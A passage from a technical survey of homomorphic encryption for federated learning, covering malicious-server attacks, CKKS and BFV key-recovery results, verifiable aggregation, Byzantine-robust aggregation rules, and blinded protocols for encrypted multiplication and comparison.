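Mansouri and colleagues object that noise from clients builds up in the sum and significantly reduces accuracy. Gilbert argues that with more clients, each can add more noise without harming the model. These claims are compatible because the total noise grows with the square root of the number of clients, while the sum of the updates grows in proportion to the number of clients, so the average becomes more accurate. Accuracy improves much less with ten hospitals than with ten thousand phones. Gilbert would rely on noise instead of secure aggregation, since noise added on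 the device works whatever the server does. But Gilbert judges the amount of noise by whether known reconstruction attacks fail, which is weaker than a proven bound on ε, and attacks have improved since 2022.

CKKS leaves a small error in its results, and Morona-Mínguez and colleagues suggest that this error might count towards differential privacy. But at a precision of 30 bits, the error is about a billionth of the largest possible value, far too little to hide a patient's contribution. With BFV, clients have to add the noise for differential privacy as whole numbers, which takes up part of the space for the message.

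### Decrypting the wrong ciphertext

The product of a hundred Paillier ciphertexts looks just like a single ciphertext, so a malicious server can disguise hospital A's ciphertext with fresh randomness, as described earlier, and present it as the total.

The encoding of the updates happens to offer a little protection, but the server can get around it by multiplying. With 8-bit codes and a limit of α = 1, hospital A's change of +0.20 has the code 153. A key holder who expects the sum of three codes would decode 153 as −1.8, which looks suspicious. If the server first multiplies the encrypted code by 3, the key holder gets 459, which decodes to an ordinary 0.6. The server then divides this by 3 to get A's 0.20.

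This attack threatens designs with an outside authority and designs with threshold decryption, in which clients help decrypt whatever ciphertext the server sends them. It fails against the protocol of Morona-Mínguez and colleagues in which each client has its own key, because the clients' decryption shares do not depend on the server's result and the keys cancel only in the full total.

As a defence, the server could publish all the signed ciphertexts so that clients can add them up themselves. With 32 clients and encrypted updates of 492 MB, as in the joint-key design measured earlier, each client would have to download 15.7 GB per round.

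### Checking the server's addition

Verifiable aggregation replaces this download with a short proof. It aims for what Mansouri and colleagues call aggregate integrity, meaning that a malicious server cannot give clients a false total without them noticing.

Clients can do this with a homomorphic hash, a short fingerprint of an update that anyone can combine with other fingerprints. In a toy version, the fingerprint of *m* is 2ᵐ modulo 23. One client sends 4, with the fingerprint 16, and another sends 9, with the fingerprint 6. Multiplying the fingerprints gives 96, which is 4 modulo 23. A client that receives the total 13 computes 2¹³, which is also 4 modulo 23, and accepts. If the server had returned the first client's 4 as the total, the fingerprint would have been 16, and the client would have rejected it. For a long update, clients use a different base for each parameter and multiply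 the results, so the fingerprint stays the same length. They also sign their fingerprints to stop the server from replacing them.

*PriVeriFL* (Wang, Polato and colleagues, 2024) combines a homomorphic hash and signatures with Paillier encryption. The extra traffic for verification is almost negligible and does not depend on the size of the model, though computing a hash takes longer for a larger model. Earlier designs need more communication. According to the paper, two schemes built on the masking method need four exchanges of messages per training round, and the verification traffic of one based on ElGamal grows with the number of parameters.

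PriVeriFL also requires only 1.65% of the traffic and 0.88% of the computation of conventional Paillier encryption. Most of this reduction probably comes from packing, which alone can reduce the overhead about a hundredfold. The rest comes from leaving the high-order bits of each parameter unencrypted, because Wang and colleagues found that those bits did not reveal sensitive information in their tests. Leaving them unencrypted carries the same risk as other forms of selective encryption.

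Verification protects privacy only if it happens before the decrypted result is released, so the key holder should compare fingerprints first. In the first version of PriVeriFL, clients decrypt the result themselves, so a server that substitutes one client's ciphertext for the total exposes that client's update to the other clients but does not see it. In a design that returns the total to the server, clients who check it afterwards discover the substitution only after the server has seen the update. A plain hash also lets anyone confirm a correct guess of an entire update, because the same update always has the same fingerprint.

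A correct sum can still include harmful updates or updates from fake clients. Wang and colleagues assume that even malicious participants train honestly because they want a good model, and that honest ones will leave if the model stops improving.

### How an approximate result gives away the key

With CKKS encryption, even a server that adds correctly may learn more than it should. Li and Micciancio (2021) showed in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* that someone who has a ciphertext and its approximate decryption can often compute the secret key.

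The toy lattice scheme is enough to show how. It works modulo 1000 with a scale factor of 50, and the secret key is 7. The sum of two ciphertexts was *a* = 439 and *b* = 578, and CKKS returned 13.02 as the total. To attack the scheme:

- Multiply 13.02 by 50 to get 651, which is *b* + 7*a* modulo 1000.
- Subtract *b* to get 73, which must be the key times 439.
- Divide by 439 modulo 1000, which means multiplying by 959, because 439 × 959 = 421,001. The result is 73 × 959 = 70,007, or 7.

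The attacker needs neither message. The exact answer of 13 would have led to 72 instead of 73, and then to a false key of 48. The errors make it hard to find the key from ciphertexts, but the attacker can use the approximate answer to work out exactly how large the error was.

Real keys are polynomials with thousands of coefficients, but the same division works for them, and for most choices of modulus one ciphertext is enough. Li and Micciancio tested the attack on five open-source libraries, including Microsoft SEAL, and recovered keys within seconds. The attack worked after computing averages of squares, logistic functions and exponentials, so longer computations did not protect the key. Some runs failed with a 50-bit scale factor and inputs of 64 or more, because rounding during decoding made the last digits inaccurate. Li and Micciancio consider these settings insecure too, since a slower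 attack could in theory find the key.

In federated learning, the server already has the encrypted total. If the clients share a CKKS key and send the decrypted model back to the server, it can compute the key and read every update without any collusion. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* warns that a data owner who receives the decrypted model may also be able to recover the key and decrypt the other owners' data.

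Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger definition of security, IND-CPA-D (indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack with a decryption oracle), to cover such cases. As in the test for semantic security, the attacker submits pairs of messages, receives encryptions of either all the first messages or all the second, and has to guess which. The attacker may also choose computations on these ciphertexts and ask for the decrypted result, but only if the first messages and the second messages would give the same result. For example, an attacker who submits the pairs (4, 9) and (9, 4) may ask for the sum, because it is 13 either way. An exact result of 13 doesn't help the attacker, but a result of 13.02 includes the error, which the attacker can use to find the key.

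### Decryption failures in exact schemes

Exact schemes such as BFV do not automatically meet the new definition, although Li and Micciancio believed they did. Two 2024 papers showed this: *Attacks Against the INDCPA-D Security of Exact FHE Schemes* (Cheon, Choe and colleagues) and *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes* (Checri, Sirdey and colleagues). BFV hides the error by rounding, but an attacker can increase the error until rounding gives the wrong answer.

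Suppose the attacker has an encryption of 0 in the toy scheme, with *a* = 321 and *b* = 756, and wants to find its error, which is 3. Adding the ciphertext to itself multiplies the error. The sum of eight copies has an error of 24, which is below half the scale factor, so it decrypts to 0. The sum of nine copies has an error of 27 and decrypts to 1. The only whole number that fits both results is 3. Working modulo 1000, the attacker subtracts 756 from 3 to get 247, divides by 321, and again finds the key, 7.

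The attack by Checri and colleagues needed a few thousand ciphertexts and up to about a million additions and decryptions against real parameters, and typically took less than an hour on a laptop. It worked on BFV in SEAL, OpenFHE and Lattigo. It failed against HElib, which tracks an upper bound on the error and does not decrypt when that bound gets too high.

Federated learning can reach a million decryptions in 500 rounds. Each round decrypts one total, but for a model with 16.4 million parameters, that total fills 2,000 ciphertexts of 8,192 numbers each. *Unveiling the (in)Security of Threshold FHE-Based Federated Learning* (Bendoukha, Sirdey and colleagues, 2025) adapted the attacks to federated learning and found that either the server or a single client could recover the key. The attacks had very little effect on training or on the final model, so the other participants might not notice.

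Clients with a single BFV key can defend themselves by choosing a modulus large enough to make the chance of incorrect decryption negligible. Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025) say that this stops the existing attacks on exact schemes such as BFV.

### Smudging noise and what it costs

In threshold decryption, the clients' decryption shares add up to the scaled total before rounding, so anyone who collects them sees the error directly, in both BFV and CKKS. Keeping decryption failures rare does not prevent this, so clients add smudging noise to their shares.

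Smudging hides the original error by adding much larger random noise. Suppose the error is 10 and a client adds a random whole number between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000. The error shifts the range of possible results by 10, and only results at the very ends give any hint of the shift, which happens about 1 time in 200,000. Cryptographers want a much smaller chance, so for a security level of λ bits they usually recommend noise with 2^λ times the variance of the error. At 128 bits, the noise's standard deviation is therefore 2⁶⁴ times the error's.

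The modulus must be large enough to hold this noise. With 32 clients and polynomials of 8,192 coefficients, the error in a total can reach about 2²⁸ under the bounds given by Morona-Mínguez and colleagues. A result with 20 bits of precision then needs a modulus of about 50 bits. Smudging adds 64 bits, plus 5 because all 32 clients add noise, so the modulus grows to about 119 bits and each ciphertext coefficient becomes more than twice as long.

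The design with separate keys avoids this, because clients remove the original errors during decryption and have nothing left to hide. They only have to remember those errors until the end of the round. These are the settings behind the times and sizes reported earlier for 32 clients:

| Design | Coefficients per polynomial | Modulus | Precision | Polynomials sent per ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
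| BFV, own keys | 2,048 | 42 bits | 21 bits | 1 |
| CKKS, own keys | 2,048 | 42 bits | 30 bits | 1 |
| BFV, joint key | 8,192 | 120 bits | 20 bits | 2 |
| CKKS, joint key | 8,192 | 120 bits | 20 bits | 2 |

The encrypted update is 5.7 times smaller because it has half as many polynomials and a modulus about a third as long. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues estimate an eightfold saving at 20 bits of precision, but their formula omits BFV's requirement that the modulus also exceed the square of the number of possible messages. The saving shrinks as precision rises, to about 3.3-fold at 128 bits.

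Most of the time saved is in decryption, because smudging noise does not fit in the 64-bit numbers that processors handle natively, so it is slow to generate and add. Separate keys lose some of this advantage at very high precision. With CKKS at 80 bits, decryption took 13.2 seconds instead of 2.3, because the results no longer fit in 64 bits either. The measurements used random numbers as updates and excluded network time.

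Researchers disagree about whether CKKS is still useful once clients add smudging noise. Checri and colleagues argue that a threshold version is either insecure or so noisy that its results lose their precision. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues reply that a larger scale factor restores the precision, and that CKKS can then be at least as compact as BFV. Their measurements support the claim about compactness, since the joint-key versions of both schemes kept 20 bits with the same modulus, but CKKS took about 40% longer.

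### Which computations a definition should cover

IND-CPA-D lets the attacker choose any computation that the encryption parameters allow, so the smudging noise has to hide the largest error any such computation could produce. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026), an earlier paper by Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, notes that this often makes the parameters impractically large. In *Application-Aware Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (2024), Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues propose a weaker definition that guarantees security only for the computations users specify in advance.

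Averaging suits this approach because the server only has to add one ciphertext from each client, and the largest possible error is easy to calculate. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues adopt the weaker definition and assume that clients and server follow their instructions exactly. *The pitfalls of Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, a 2024 talk at the Black Alps security conference, described the field as "divided" over how to achieve IND-CPA-D both practically and provably.

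The weaker definition is reasonable for semi-honest servers, but the attacks on exact schemes work because someone runs a computation the designers did not plan for. A server could add a thousand encryptions of zero to the total, which would multiply the error without changing the sum. If the result still rounded correctly, a homomorphic hash would not detect this, because it checks only the decrypted total. Clients who rely on the weaker definition therefore need a way to check the ciphertext before they help decrypt it.

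## Why addition is not enough for robust aggregation

If the server can only add client updates, a single Byzantine client can determine the model everyone receives. Robust aggregation rules prevent this, but they need to compare updates or multiply them together, which the server cannot do using addition alone.

### What the server can build from additions

The three operations of an additive scheme (adding ciphertexts, multiplying by a known number and adding a constant) let the server compute any linear function of the updates, but nothing else. At the start, each ciphertext contains a single update, which is itself a very simple linear function. Adding two linear functions gives another linear function, and so does multiplying one by a known number or adding a constant. However many steps the server takes, the result therefore decrypts to

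*w*₀ + *w*₁*u*₁ + … + *w*_K *u*_K

The weights cannot depend on the encrypted values, even with packing. The server can multiply a packed BFV ciphertext by a known polynomial, but each new coefficient is still a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights set by that polynomial.

The median is not a function of this kind, even for three clients who send only zeros and ones. The median of 0, 0, 0 is 0, so *w*₀ would have to be 0. The median of 1, 0, 0 is also 0, so *w*₁ would have to be 0, and the same goes for *w*₂ and *w*₃. The function would then always give 0, but the median of 1, 1, 1 is 1.

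### One client can choose the result

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no linear rule tolerates even one Byzantine client. Suppose the server computes the sum of λₖ*u*ₖ over all clients, where no weight λₖ is zero, and client *K* wants the result to be *U*. It sends

*u*_K = (*U* − Σ λₖ*u*ₖ) / λ_K

where the sum runs over the other clients. The server multiplies this by λ_K and adds the other clients' terms, which cancel and leave *U*.

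Suppose four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for one model parameter, and an attacker controls a fifth client and tries to make the average −5. The five values must add up to −25 and the honest ones add up to 4, so the attacker sends −29. The server could exclude this value by giving it a weight of zero in the average, but first it has to find out which client sent it.

Blanchard and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everyone else's update. Encryption seems to prevent this, but a rough guess of the sum of those updates is enough to do damage. Suppose one of five clients is an attacker who wants the average to be −5. If the attacker estimates the honest sum as 4.2 instead of 4 and sends −29.2, the average is −5.04.

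An attacker who can see the other clients' ciphertexts before sending its own doesn't have to guess their updates. The update it needs is the total it wants minus the sum of the other updates, and because this formula is linear, the attacker can evaluate it on encrypted values. Under Paillier, it encrypts the total it wants and multiplies the result by the inverses of the other clients' ciphertexts. The server's total then equals the one the attacker chose, although the attacker never learned the other updates. Private connections to the server prevent this version of the attack unless the server colludes with the attacker.

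### Rules that limit one client's influence

Now suppose the fifth client sends 100. The mean of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100 is 20.8, although the four honest clients each sent a value of about 1.

The coordinate-wise median takes each model parameter separately, sorts the clients' values and picks the middle one, or averages the middle two if the number of clients is even. In the example it gives 1.0, and it would still give 1.0 if the attacker sent a million.

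The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also sorts the values for each parameter, but it drops the *f* lowest and the *f* highest and averages the rest, where *f* is the number of Byzantine clients it should tolerate. With *f* = 1, it drops 0.9 and 100 and averages the other three values to get 1.03. This rule uses more of the honest data than the median, but here it also discards an honest value, and the attacker still raises the result slightly. With 2*f* + 1 clients, only the median remains after trimming.

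Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one client's whole update. For each client, the server finds the *K* − *f* − 2 other updates closest to that client's and adds up their squared distances. The client with the lowest total wins. The rule requires *K* to be greater than 2*f* + 2, so five clients are just enough for *f* = 1, and each score then uses the two nearest updates:

| Update | Two nearest | Score |
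|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 19,582 |

Krum returns 1.0. It ignores distant updates because two attackers could otherwise help each other. Suppose five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, one attacker sends 100, and a second sends 17.5, which is the mean of all seven values. The mean of a set of values has the smallest sum of squared distances to them. A rule that counted all the distances would therefore pick 17.5, whose sum is about 8,168, compared with over 10,000 for every honest update.

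MultiKrum averages the *m* updates with the lowest scores instead of taking only the best one. In the five-client example, averaging the best four updates gives 1.0.

Norm clipping shrinks updates that are too long. The norm ‖*u*‖ of an update *u* is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The server picks a limit *S* and multiplies each update by min(1, *S*/‖*u*‖), which shortens longer updates to length *S* without changing their direction and leaves the rest unchanged. The server then takes the ordinary mean. With a limit of 1.5, the attacker's 100 becomes 1.5 and the mean is 1.1. Some systems reset the limit each round. According to *AegisFL* (Chen, Qu and Xu, 2024), *FLAME* sets it to the median of the distances between the clients' models and the current global model.

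Cosine-similarity scoring looks at direction. The cosine similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is

cos(*a*, *b*) = ⟨*a*, *b*⟩ / (‖*a*‖ · ‖*b*‖)

where the inner product ⟨*a*, *b*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In one common version, the server compares each update with a reference update, replaces negative similarities with zero, and uses the results as weights in an average. With the reference (3, 4), the update (4, 3) gets a weight of 24/25 = 0.96, and (−30, −40) gets a weight of zero. But (300, 400) gets the full weight of 1 despite its size, so several of these designs also require every update to have length 1.

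In the designs that Chen and colleagues review, the reference may be an update the server trains on its own small, clean data set, or the coordinate-wise median of the clients' updates. Another design, *ShieldFL*, uses the update least similar to the previous global update as its baseline and gives more weight to updates that differ from that baseline.

### How much protection the rules give

*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) measures an aggregation rule by its robustness coefficient. This coefficient is based on the squared distance between the rule's output and the mean of the honest updates, divided by the variance of the honest updates (their average squared distance from that mean). It is the largest value this ratio can take, whatever the clients send and whichever *f* of them are Byzantine. The coefficient is infinite when the rule is to take the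 mean of all updates.

No rule can bring the coefficient below *f*/(*K* − 2*f*), which is 1/3 for five clients and one attacker. Suppose four clients send 0 and the fifth sends 1. If the four are honest, their variance is zero, so a robust rule must output 0, because any other output would make the ratio infinite. But the attacker may be one of the four. The honest updates are then 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875, and the ratio is 0.0625/0.1875 = 1/3. The rule cannot avoid this error because it receives the same inputs in both cases.

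For the same five clients, Bareilles and colleagues' bounds put Krum's coefficient between 1 and 7.8, and MultiKrum's between 1.3 and 4.4 if it averages four updates. Practitioners had long preferred MultiKrum, but their paper gave the first proof that it is robust.

A finite coefficient limits the damage to an amount proportional to how much honest clients disagree, so hospitals with very different patients get less protection than hospitals with similar ones. An attacker can also exploit the disagreement. In the well-known "a little is enough" attack, the attacker sends the honest mean shifted by a small multiple of the honest standard deviation, which is hard to distinguish from an honest update. Chen and colleagues argue that the server should be able to switch rules, because attackers who know the rule can tailor their updates to it.

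### What each rule has to compute

The table counts operations on encrypted numbers for *K* clients and *d* parameters, assuming nobody may see intermediate results. It leaves out additions and multiplications by known numbers, which additive schemes can do. It also leaves out the multiplications inside a comparison, division or square root, and the few products whose number does not grow with *d*.

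| Rule | Products | Comparisons | Divisions | Square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | *Kd* | *K*(*K* + 1)*d*/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | *Kd* | *K*(*K* + 1)*d*/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Krum | *K*(*K* + 1)*d*/2 | *K*(*K*² + 1)/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Norm clipping, known limit | 2*Kd* | *K* | *K* | *K* |
| Cosine scoring, encrypted reference | (3*K* + 1)*d* | *K* | *K* + 1 | *K* + 1 |

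The counts for the median and trimmed mean follow the method in *SABLE* (Choffrut, Sirdey and colleagues, 2023). For each parameter, the server compares every pair of values and adds up the encrypted results to get each value's rank. It then tests whether each rank is one of those to be kept, which gives an encrypted 1 or 0. Finally, it multiplies each value by its 1 or 0 and adds the products. The trimmed mean also requires dividing by *K* − 2*f*, which clients can do after decryption because this number is public.

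Sorting encrypted values takes more computation than ordinary sorting because the server cannot read the results of its comparisons. An ordinary algorithm uses earlier results to choose each comparison and can sort ten numbers with 22 comparisons. A sorting network, which fixes the order of comparisons in advance, can sort them with 29, so encrypted sorting does not strictly require comparing all 45 pairs, although Choffrut and colleagues say it does. But many of the network's comparisons have to wait for earlier ones, which is a serious disadvantage when each one already involves a long chain of multiplications. The system by Touat and colleagues finds a median by counting how many values lie below a series of thresholds, but somebody still has to compare each value with each threshold.

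With ten clients and a million parameters, the median takes 55 million comparisons and 10 million products. Krum takes 55 million products but only 505 comparisons, because it reduces each pair of updates to a single distance before comparing.

Choffrut and colleagues also considered rules that are harder to compute. Minimum diameter averaging averages the most compact group of *K* − *f* updates, which means checking 3,003 groups when there are 15 clients and *f* = 5. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The best-known way to approximate it repeatedly divides one encrypted number by another.

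The server can avoid some of the operations in the table. If it can read the reference update, it can compute the inner product of the reference and an encrypted update by addition alone, because the entries of the reference are known weights. If clients also scale their updates to length 1 before encrypting them, this inner product is the cosine similarity, with no division or square root needed. But a Byzantine client can skip the scaling, so the server has to check the length, which takes *d* products per client. The server also has to check whether the similarity is negative and multiply the update by its encrypted score.

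Avoiding comparisons can make a rule fragile. A rule from *FheFL*, another system that Chen and colleagues review, gives each client's model the weight 1 − *d*ₖ/*D*, where *d*ₖ is its squared distance from the current global model and *D* is the sum of these distances over all clients. If the global model is a single number, currently 0, and four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 while an attacker sends 100, the attacker accounts for almost all of *D* and gets a weight of 0.0004, so the weighted average is 1.01. But if a second attacker also sends 100, each attacker accounts for only about half of *D* and gets a weight of about 0.5. The weighted average is then 20.8, while the median of the six values is 1.05.

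### Could someone find a way to multiply?

The proof that additions give only linear functions assumes that the server uses only the scheme's three operations. But a ciphertext is a number or a pair of numbers, and the server can do any calculation with it. Some cleverer procedure that needs only the public key might be able to multiply the hidden messages.

For exponential ElGamal, such a procedure would break the scheme. ElGamal is secure only if the computational Diffie–Hellman problem is hard, which means that nobody can efficiently compute *g*^(*ab*) from *g*, *g*ᵃ and *g*ᵇ without knowing *a* or *b*. Someone with a public multiplication procedure could solve the problem as follows:

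1. Pick a secret key *x* and compute the public key *h* = *g*ˣ.
2. Encrypt *a* without knowing it. An encryption of *a* is (*g*ʸ, *g*ᵃ · *h*ʸ), and *g*ᵃ is given, so it is enough to pick a random *y*. Encrypt *b* in the same way.
3. Run the multiplication procedure on the two ciphertexts to get an encryption of *ab*.
4. Remove the mask with the secret key *x*, which leaves *g*^(*ab*).

The answer is *g*^(*ab*) itself, so the last step does not require a search for the exponent. In the earlier example modulo 23, with *g* = 2, *x* = 3 and *h* = 8, suppose the given numbers are 4 and 8. Encrypting them with *y* = 4 and *y* = 5 gives (16, 8) and (9, 13). The procedure might return (2, 6). Cubing 2 gives 8, and dividing 6 by 8 modulo 23 gives 18. This is correct, because 4 is 2², 8 is 2³, and 2⁶ = 64 is 18 modulo 23.

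An attacker could use this to decrypt any client's update. The mask in an ElGamal ciphertext is *h*ʸ = *g*^(*xy*), where *x* is now the key holder's secret key. The attacker knows *g*ˣ from the public key and *g*ʸ from the first part of the ciphertext, so it can compute the mask and divide it out.

The argument covers only procedures that work for exponents of any size, because *a* and *b* may be enormous, and that produce an ordinary ElGamal ciphertext. It does not rule out a procedure that works only for small messages or one that produces a different kind of ciphertext. *Problem Set 3* (Wu, 2019), from a cryptography course, presents a different scheme that allows any number of additions and one multiplication. It uses a pairing, a function that maps *g*ᵃ and *g*ᵇ to a power with exponent *ab* in a second group of numbers. The server can still add results in the second group but cannot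 multiply them again. One multiplication is enough to compute the squared distances in Krum, but not to compare them.

Nobody has found a public multiplication procedure for Paillier or proved that none exists. The ElGamal argument that such a procedure would solve a hard problem does not carry over, because it depends on exponents being hard to recover. In Paillier's scheme, anyone can compute *a* from (1 + *n*)ᵃ, and only the random mask hides the message.

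Supporting both addition and multiplication does not make an encryption scheme inherently insecure. *Algorithms for black box fields and their application to cryptography* (Boneh and Lipton, 1996) showed that an attacker can break any such scheme in less than exponential time if the attacker can tell when two ciphertexts contain the same message. Paillier's random masks hide this, and BFV hides it too while supporting both operations.

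The server cannot multiply Paillier-encrypted messages by itself, but it can run a two-party protocol in which it disguises the messages and the key holder helps multiply them.

### Why the server must not read a comparison

With additive encryption, the server can compute an encryption of *m*₁ − *m*₂ from encryptions of *m*₁ and *m*₂. To compare the two values, it must also determine whether the difference is negative, but no secure public-key scheme lets it do this by itself.

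The server has the public key, so it can encrypt any guess and compare it with a client's update. In the three-hospital example, A's change of +0.20 had the 8-bit code 153. Binary search finds the code in eight comparisons:

| Guess | Is A's code at least this large? | Codes still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | Yes | 128–255 |
| 192 | No | 128–191 |
| 160 | No | 128–159 |
| 144 | Yes | 144–159 |
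| 152 | Yes | 152–159 |
| 156 | No | 152–155 |
| 154 | No | 152–153 |
| 153 | Yes | 153 |

If the server could compare two encrypted numbers and see the result, it could recover a client's update by binary search, comparing each parameter with numbers it had encrypted itself. A parameter encoded in 16 bits would take 16 comparisons, so an update with a million parameters would take 16 million. An attacker would need only one comparison to break semantic security. It could propose the messages 0 and 1, receive an encryption of one of them, and compare that with its own encryption of 1. This proof applies to every public-key scheme, including lattice schemes that can multiply. Those schemes can compare encrypted numbers safely only because the result is also encrypted.

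A public equality test would break the encryption just as completely, though it would take longer to exploit. Having the key holder answer equality queries also puts the security proofs in doubt. Schäge and Vorstermans (2025) proved in *New Limits for Homomorphic Encryption* that ElGamal, Paillier and many similar schemes cannot be proven secure against attackers who can ask whether a ciphertext contains a particular message.

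Order-revealing encryption avoids the binary search by having no public key. In the scheme from *Semantically Secure Order-Revealing Encryption*, anyone can tell which of two ciphertexts contains the larger message, but nothing else, and encrypting requires a secret key. In federated learning, all clients would need that key, so a single client colluding with the server could encrypt the server's guesses. Even without collusion, the server would learn how the hospitals rank on every parameter in every round, which is much more than a median reveals.

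### Comparison as a polynomial

If the result has to stay encrypted, the server must compute it from additions and multiplications, which can produce only polynomials. The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables, counting repeats, multiplied together in any one term. Additive encryption can't multiply encrypted values together, so it is limited to degree 1.

No polynomial of any degree is a robust aggregation rule if clients can send arbitrarily large values. If the honest updates stay fixed while one attacker's value grows, a polynomial in that value either stays constant or grows without limit. A robust rule's output must stay bounded, so the polynomial could not depend on that client's value or, by the same reasoning, on any other client's. Polynomials can therefore work only on a limited range of values.

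On a limited range, a polynomial can give exact answers. If the difference *x* can only be −1, 0 or 1, then *x*(*x* − 1)/2 equals 1 when *x* is negative and 0 otherwise. If *x* can be anything from −2 to 2, the corresponding polynomial is

−*x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(3*x* + 7) / 24

which has degree 4. (Exact schemes do this arithmetic modulo a prime and replace the division by 24 with multiplication by its inverse.) In general, Choffrut and colleagues use a polynomial of degree *M*₂ − *M*₁ for differences from *M*₁ to *M*₂, which they get by fitting a curve through all the required answers.

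No other polynomial could avoid this growth. For differences from −*M* to *M*, the polynomial must be zero at the *M* + 1 integers from 0 to *M*. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere has at most as many zeros as its degree, so the degree must be at least *M* + 1.

| Bits per value | Largest difference | Minimum degree | Degree from curve fitting | Successive multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
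| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 30 | 5 |
| 8 | 255 | 256 | 510 | 9 |
| 16 | 65,535 | 65,536 | 131,070 | 17 |

The last column gives the multiplicative depth of the polynomial from curve fitting, meaning the longest chain of multiplications in which each uses the previous result. Depth grows much more slowly than degree because each multiplication can double the degree. Even so, a pairing-based scheme with its single multiplication cannot compare 2-bit numbers this way.

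Krum needs only 505 comparisons for ten clients and a million parameters, but each requires a polynomial of higher degree than a comparison for the median, because Krum compares squared distances rather than single values. With 8-bit codes, a squared distance can be as large as 255² × 1,000,000, or about 65 billion, so a single polynomial for comparing two of them would have a degree of at least 65 billion. Splitting the distances into digits and comparing those keeps the degree far lower, but it still requires encryption that can multiply.

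## Nonlinear steps with the help of the key holder

A server that can only add ciphertexts can still multiply and compare encrypted numbers if the key holder helps. The server first adds a random number to each encrypted number, a step called blinding, so that the key holder cannot see the updates. The key holder decrypts the blinded numbers, multiplies or compares them, and returns the encrypted result. The server then removes the effect of the random numbers using only additions.

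*Secure k-Nearest Neighbor Query over Encrypted Data in Outsourced Environments* (Elmehdwi, Samanthula and Jiang, 2013) shows how two semi-honest parties, one with the Paillier ciphertexts and the other with the secret key, can search an encrypted database, for example to find the heart patients most similar to a new patient. The only intermediate results either party may see are fresh ciphertexts and random numbers. Robust aggregation needs the same operations, but two well-known systems for it, PEFL and ShieldFL, did not meet this standard and exposed clients' updates.

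### Multiplying blinded numbers

The server has Enc(*x*) and Enc(*y*) and wants Enc(*xy*). It picks two random numbers, *r* and *s*, and sends Enc(*x* + *r*) and Enc(*y* + *s*) to the key holder. The key holder decrypts both, multiplies them and returns an encryption of

(*x* + *r*)(*y* + *s*) = *xy* + *sx* + *ry* + *rs*

The server knows *r* and *s*, so *sx* + *ry* + *rs* is a linear function of the encrypted values. The server computes an encryption of this sum and subtracts it.

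With *x* = 3, *y* = 5, *r* = 10 and *s* = 7, the key holder sees 13 and 12 and returns an encryption of 156. The server subtracts 7 × 3 = 21, 10 × 5 = 50 and 10 × 7 = 70, which leaves an encryption of 15, without ever seeing the 15 itself.

Under Paillier, the server picks *r* and *s* uniformly from all the numbers below *n*, and the sums wrap around at *n*. The key holder is then equally likely to see any of these numbers, whatever *x* and *y* are. This holds only if the server picks new random numbers for every value it sends.

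A product takes one round trip and three ciphertexts. A square takes two ciphertexts, because the server has to blind only one number. In *K-Nearest Neighbor Classification over Semantically Secure Encrypted Relational Data* (2024), the server computes squared distances by subtracting one encrypted vector from another, squaring each difference with the key holder's help, and adding the results. The key holder can also add up the blinded squares and encrypt only the sum, so it returns one ciphertext per distance instead of one per parameter.

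### Comparing encrypted numbers

Comparison takes more steps. A widely used protocol by Damgård, Geisler and Krøigaard (DGK) works on encrypted bits. *An efficient privacy-preserving comparison protocol in smart metering systems* (Nateghizad, Erkin and Lagendijk, 2016) describes a version for two encrypted ℓ-bit inputs, *a* and *b*.

The server computes an encryption of *z* = 2^ℓ + *a* − *b*. The top bit of *z* is 1 if *a* is at least as large as *b*, and 0 otherwise. For the 3-bit numbers 6 and 1, *z* is 8 + 6 − 1 = 13, or 1101 in binary, so the top bit is 1. To get an encryption of this bit, the server needs the quotient of *z* divided by 8:

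1. The server adds a random number, say 23, and sends an encryption of 36.
2. The key holder decrypts 36 and divides it by 8, which gives a quotient of 4 and a remainder of 4. It returns an encryption of the quotient and a separate encryption of each bit of the remainder.
3. The server divides its own 23 by 8, which gives a quotient of 2 and a remainder of 7. The difference between the quotients is 4 − 2 = 2. This is too large by 1 whenever the key holder's remainder is smaller than the server's, as it is here.

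The two parties now have to compare 4 with 7. This is easier than the original task because each of them knows one of the numbers. For each bit position *i*, the server computes an encryption of

*c*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ + 1 + 3 · (number of higher positions where the bits differ)

where *d*ᵢ is the key holder's bit and *r*ᵢ is the server's. Addition is enough for this. If the server's bit is 0, the bits differ by *d*ᵢ, and if it is 1, they differ by 1 − *d*ᵢ.

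| Position | Key holder's 4 | Server's 7 | Differences higher up | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A zero appears only if the key holder has a 0 and the server a 1 at the highest position where they differ, that is, when the key holder's number is smaller. The server cannot see whether any *c* is zero, so it multiplies each one by a random non-zero number, shuffles the results and sends them to the key holder. The key holder returns an encrypted 1 if any of them is zero and an encrypted 0 otherwise. The server subtracts this bit from the difference between the quotients and gets an encryption of 2 − 1 = 1, the top bit of 13.

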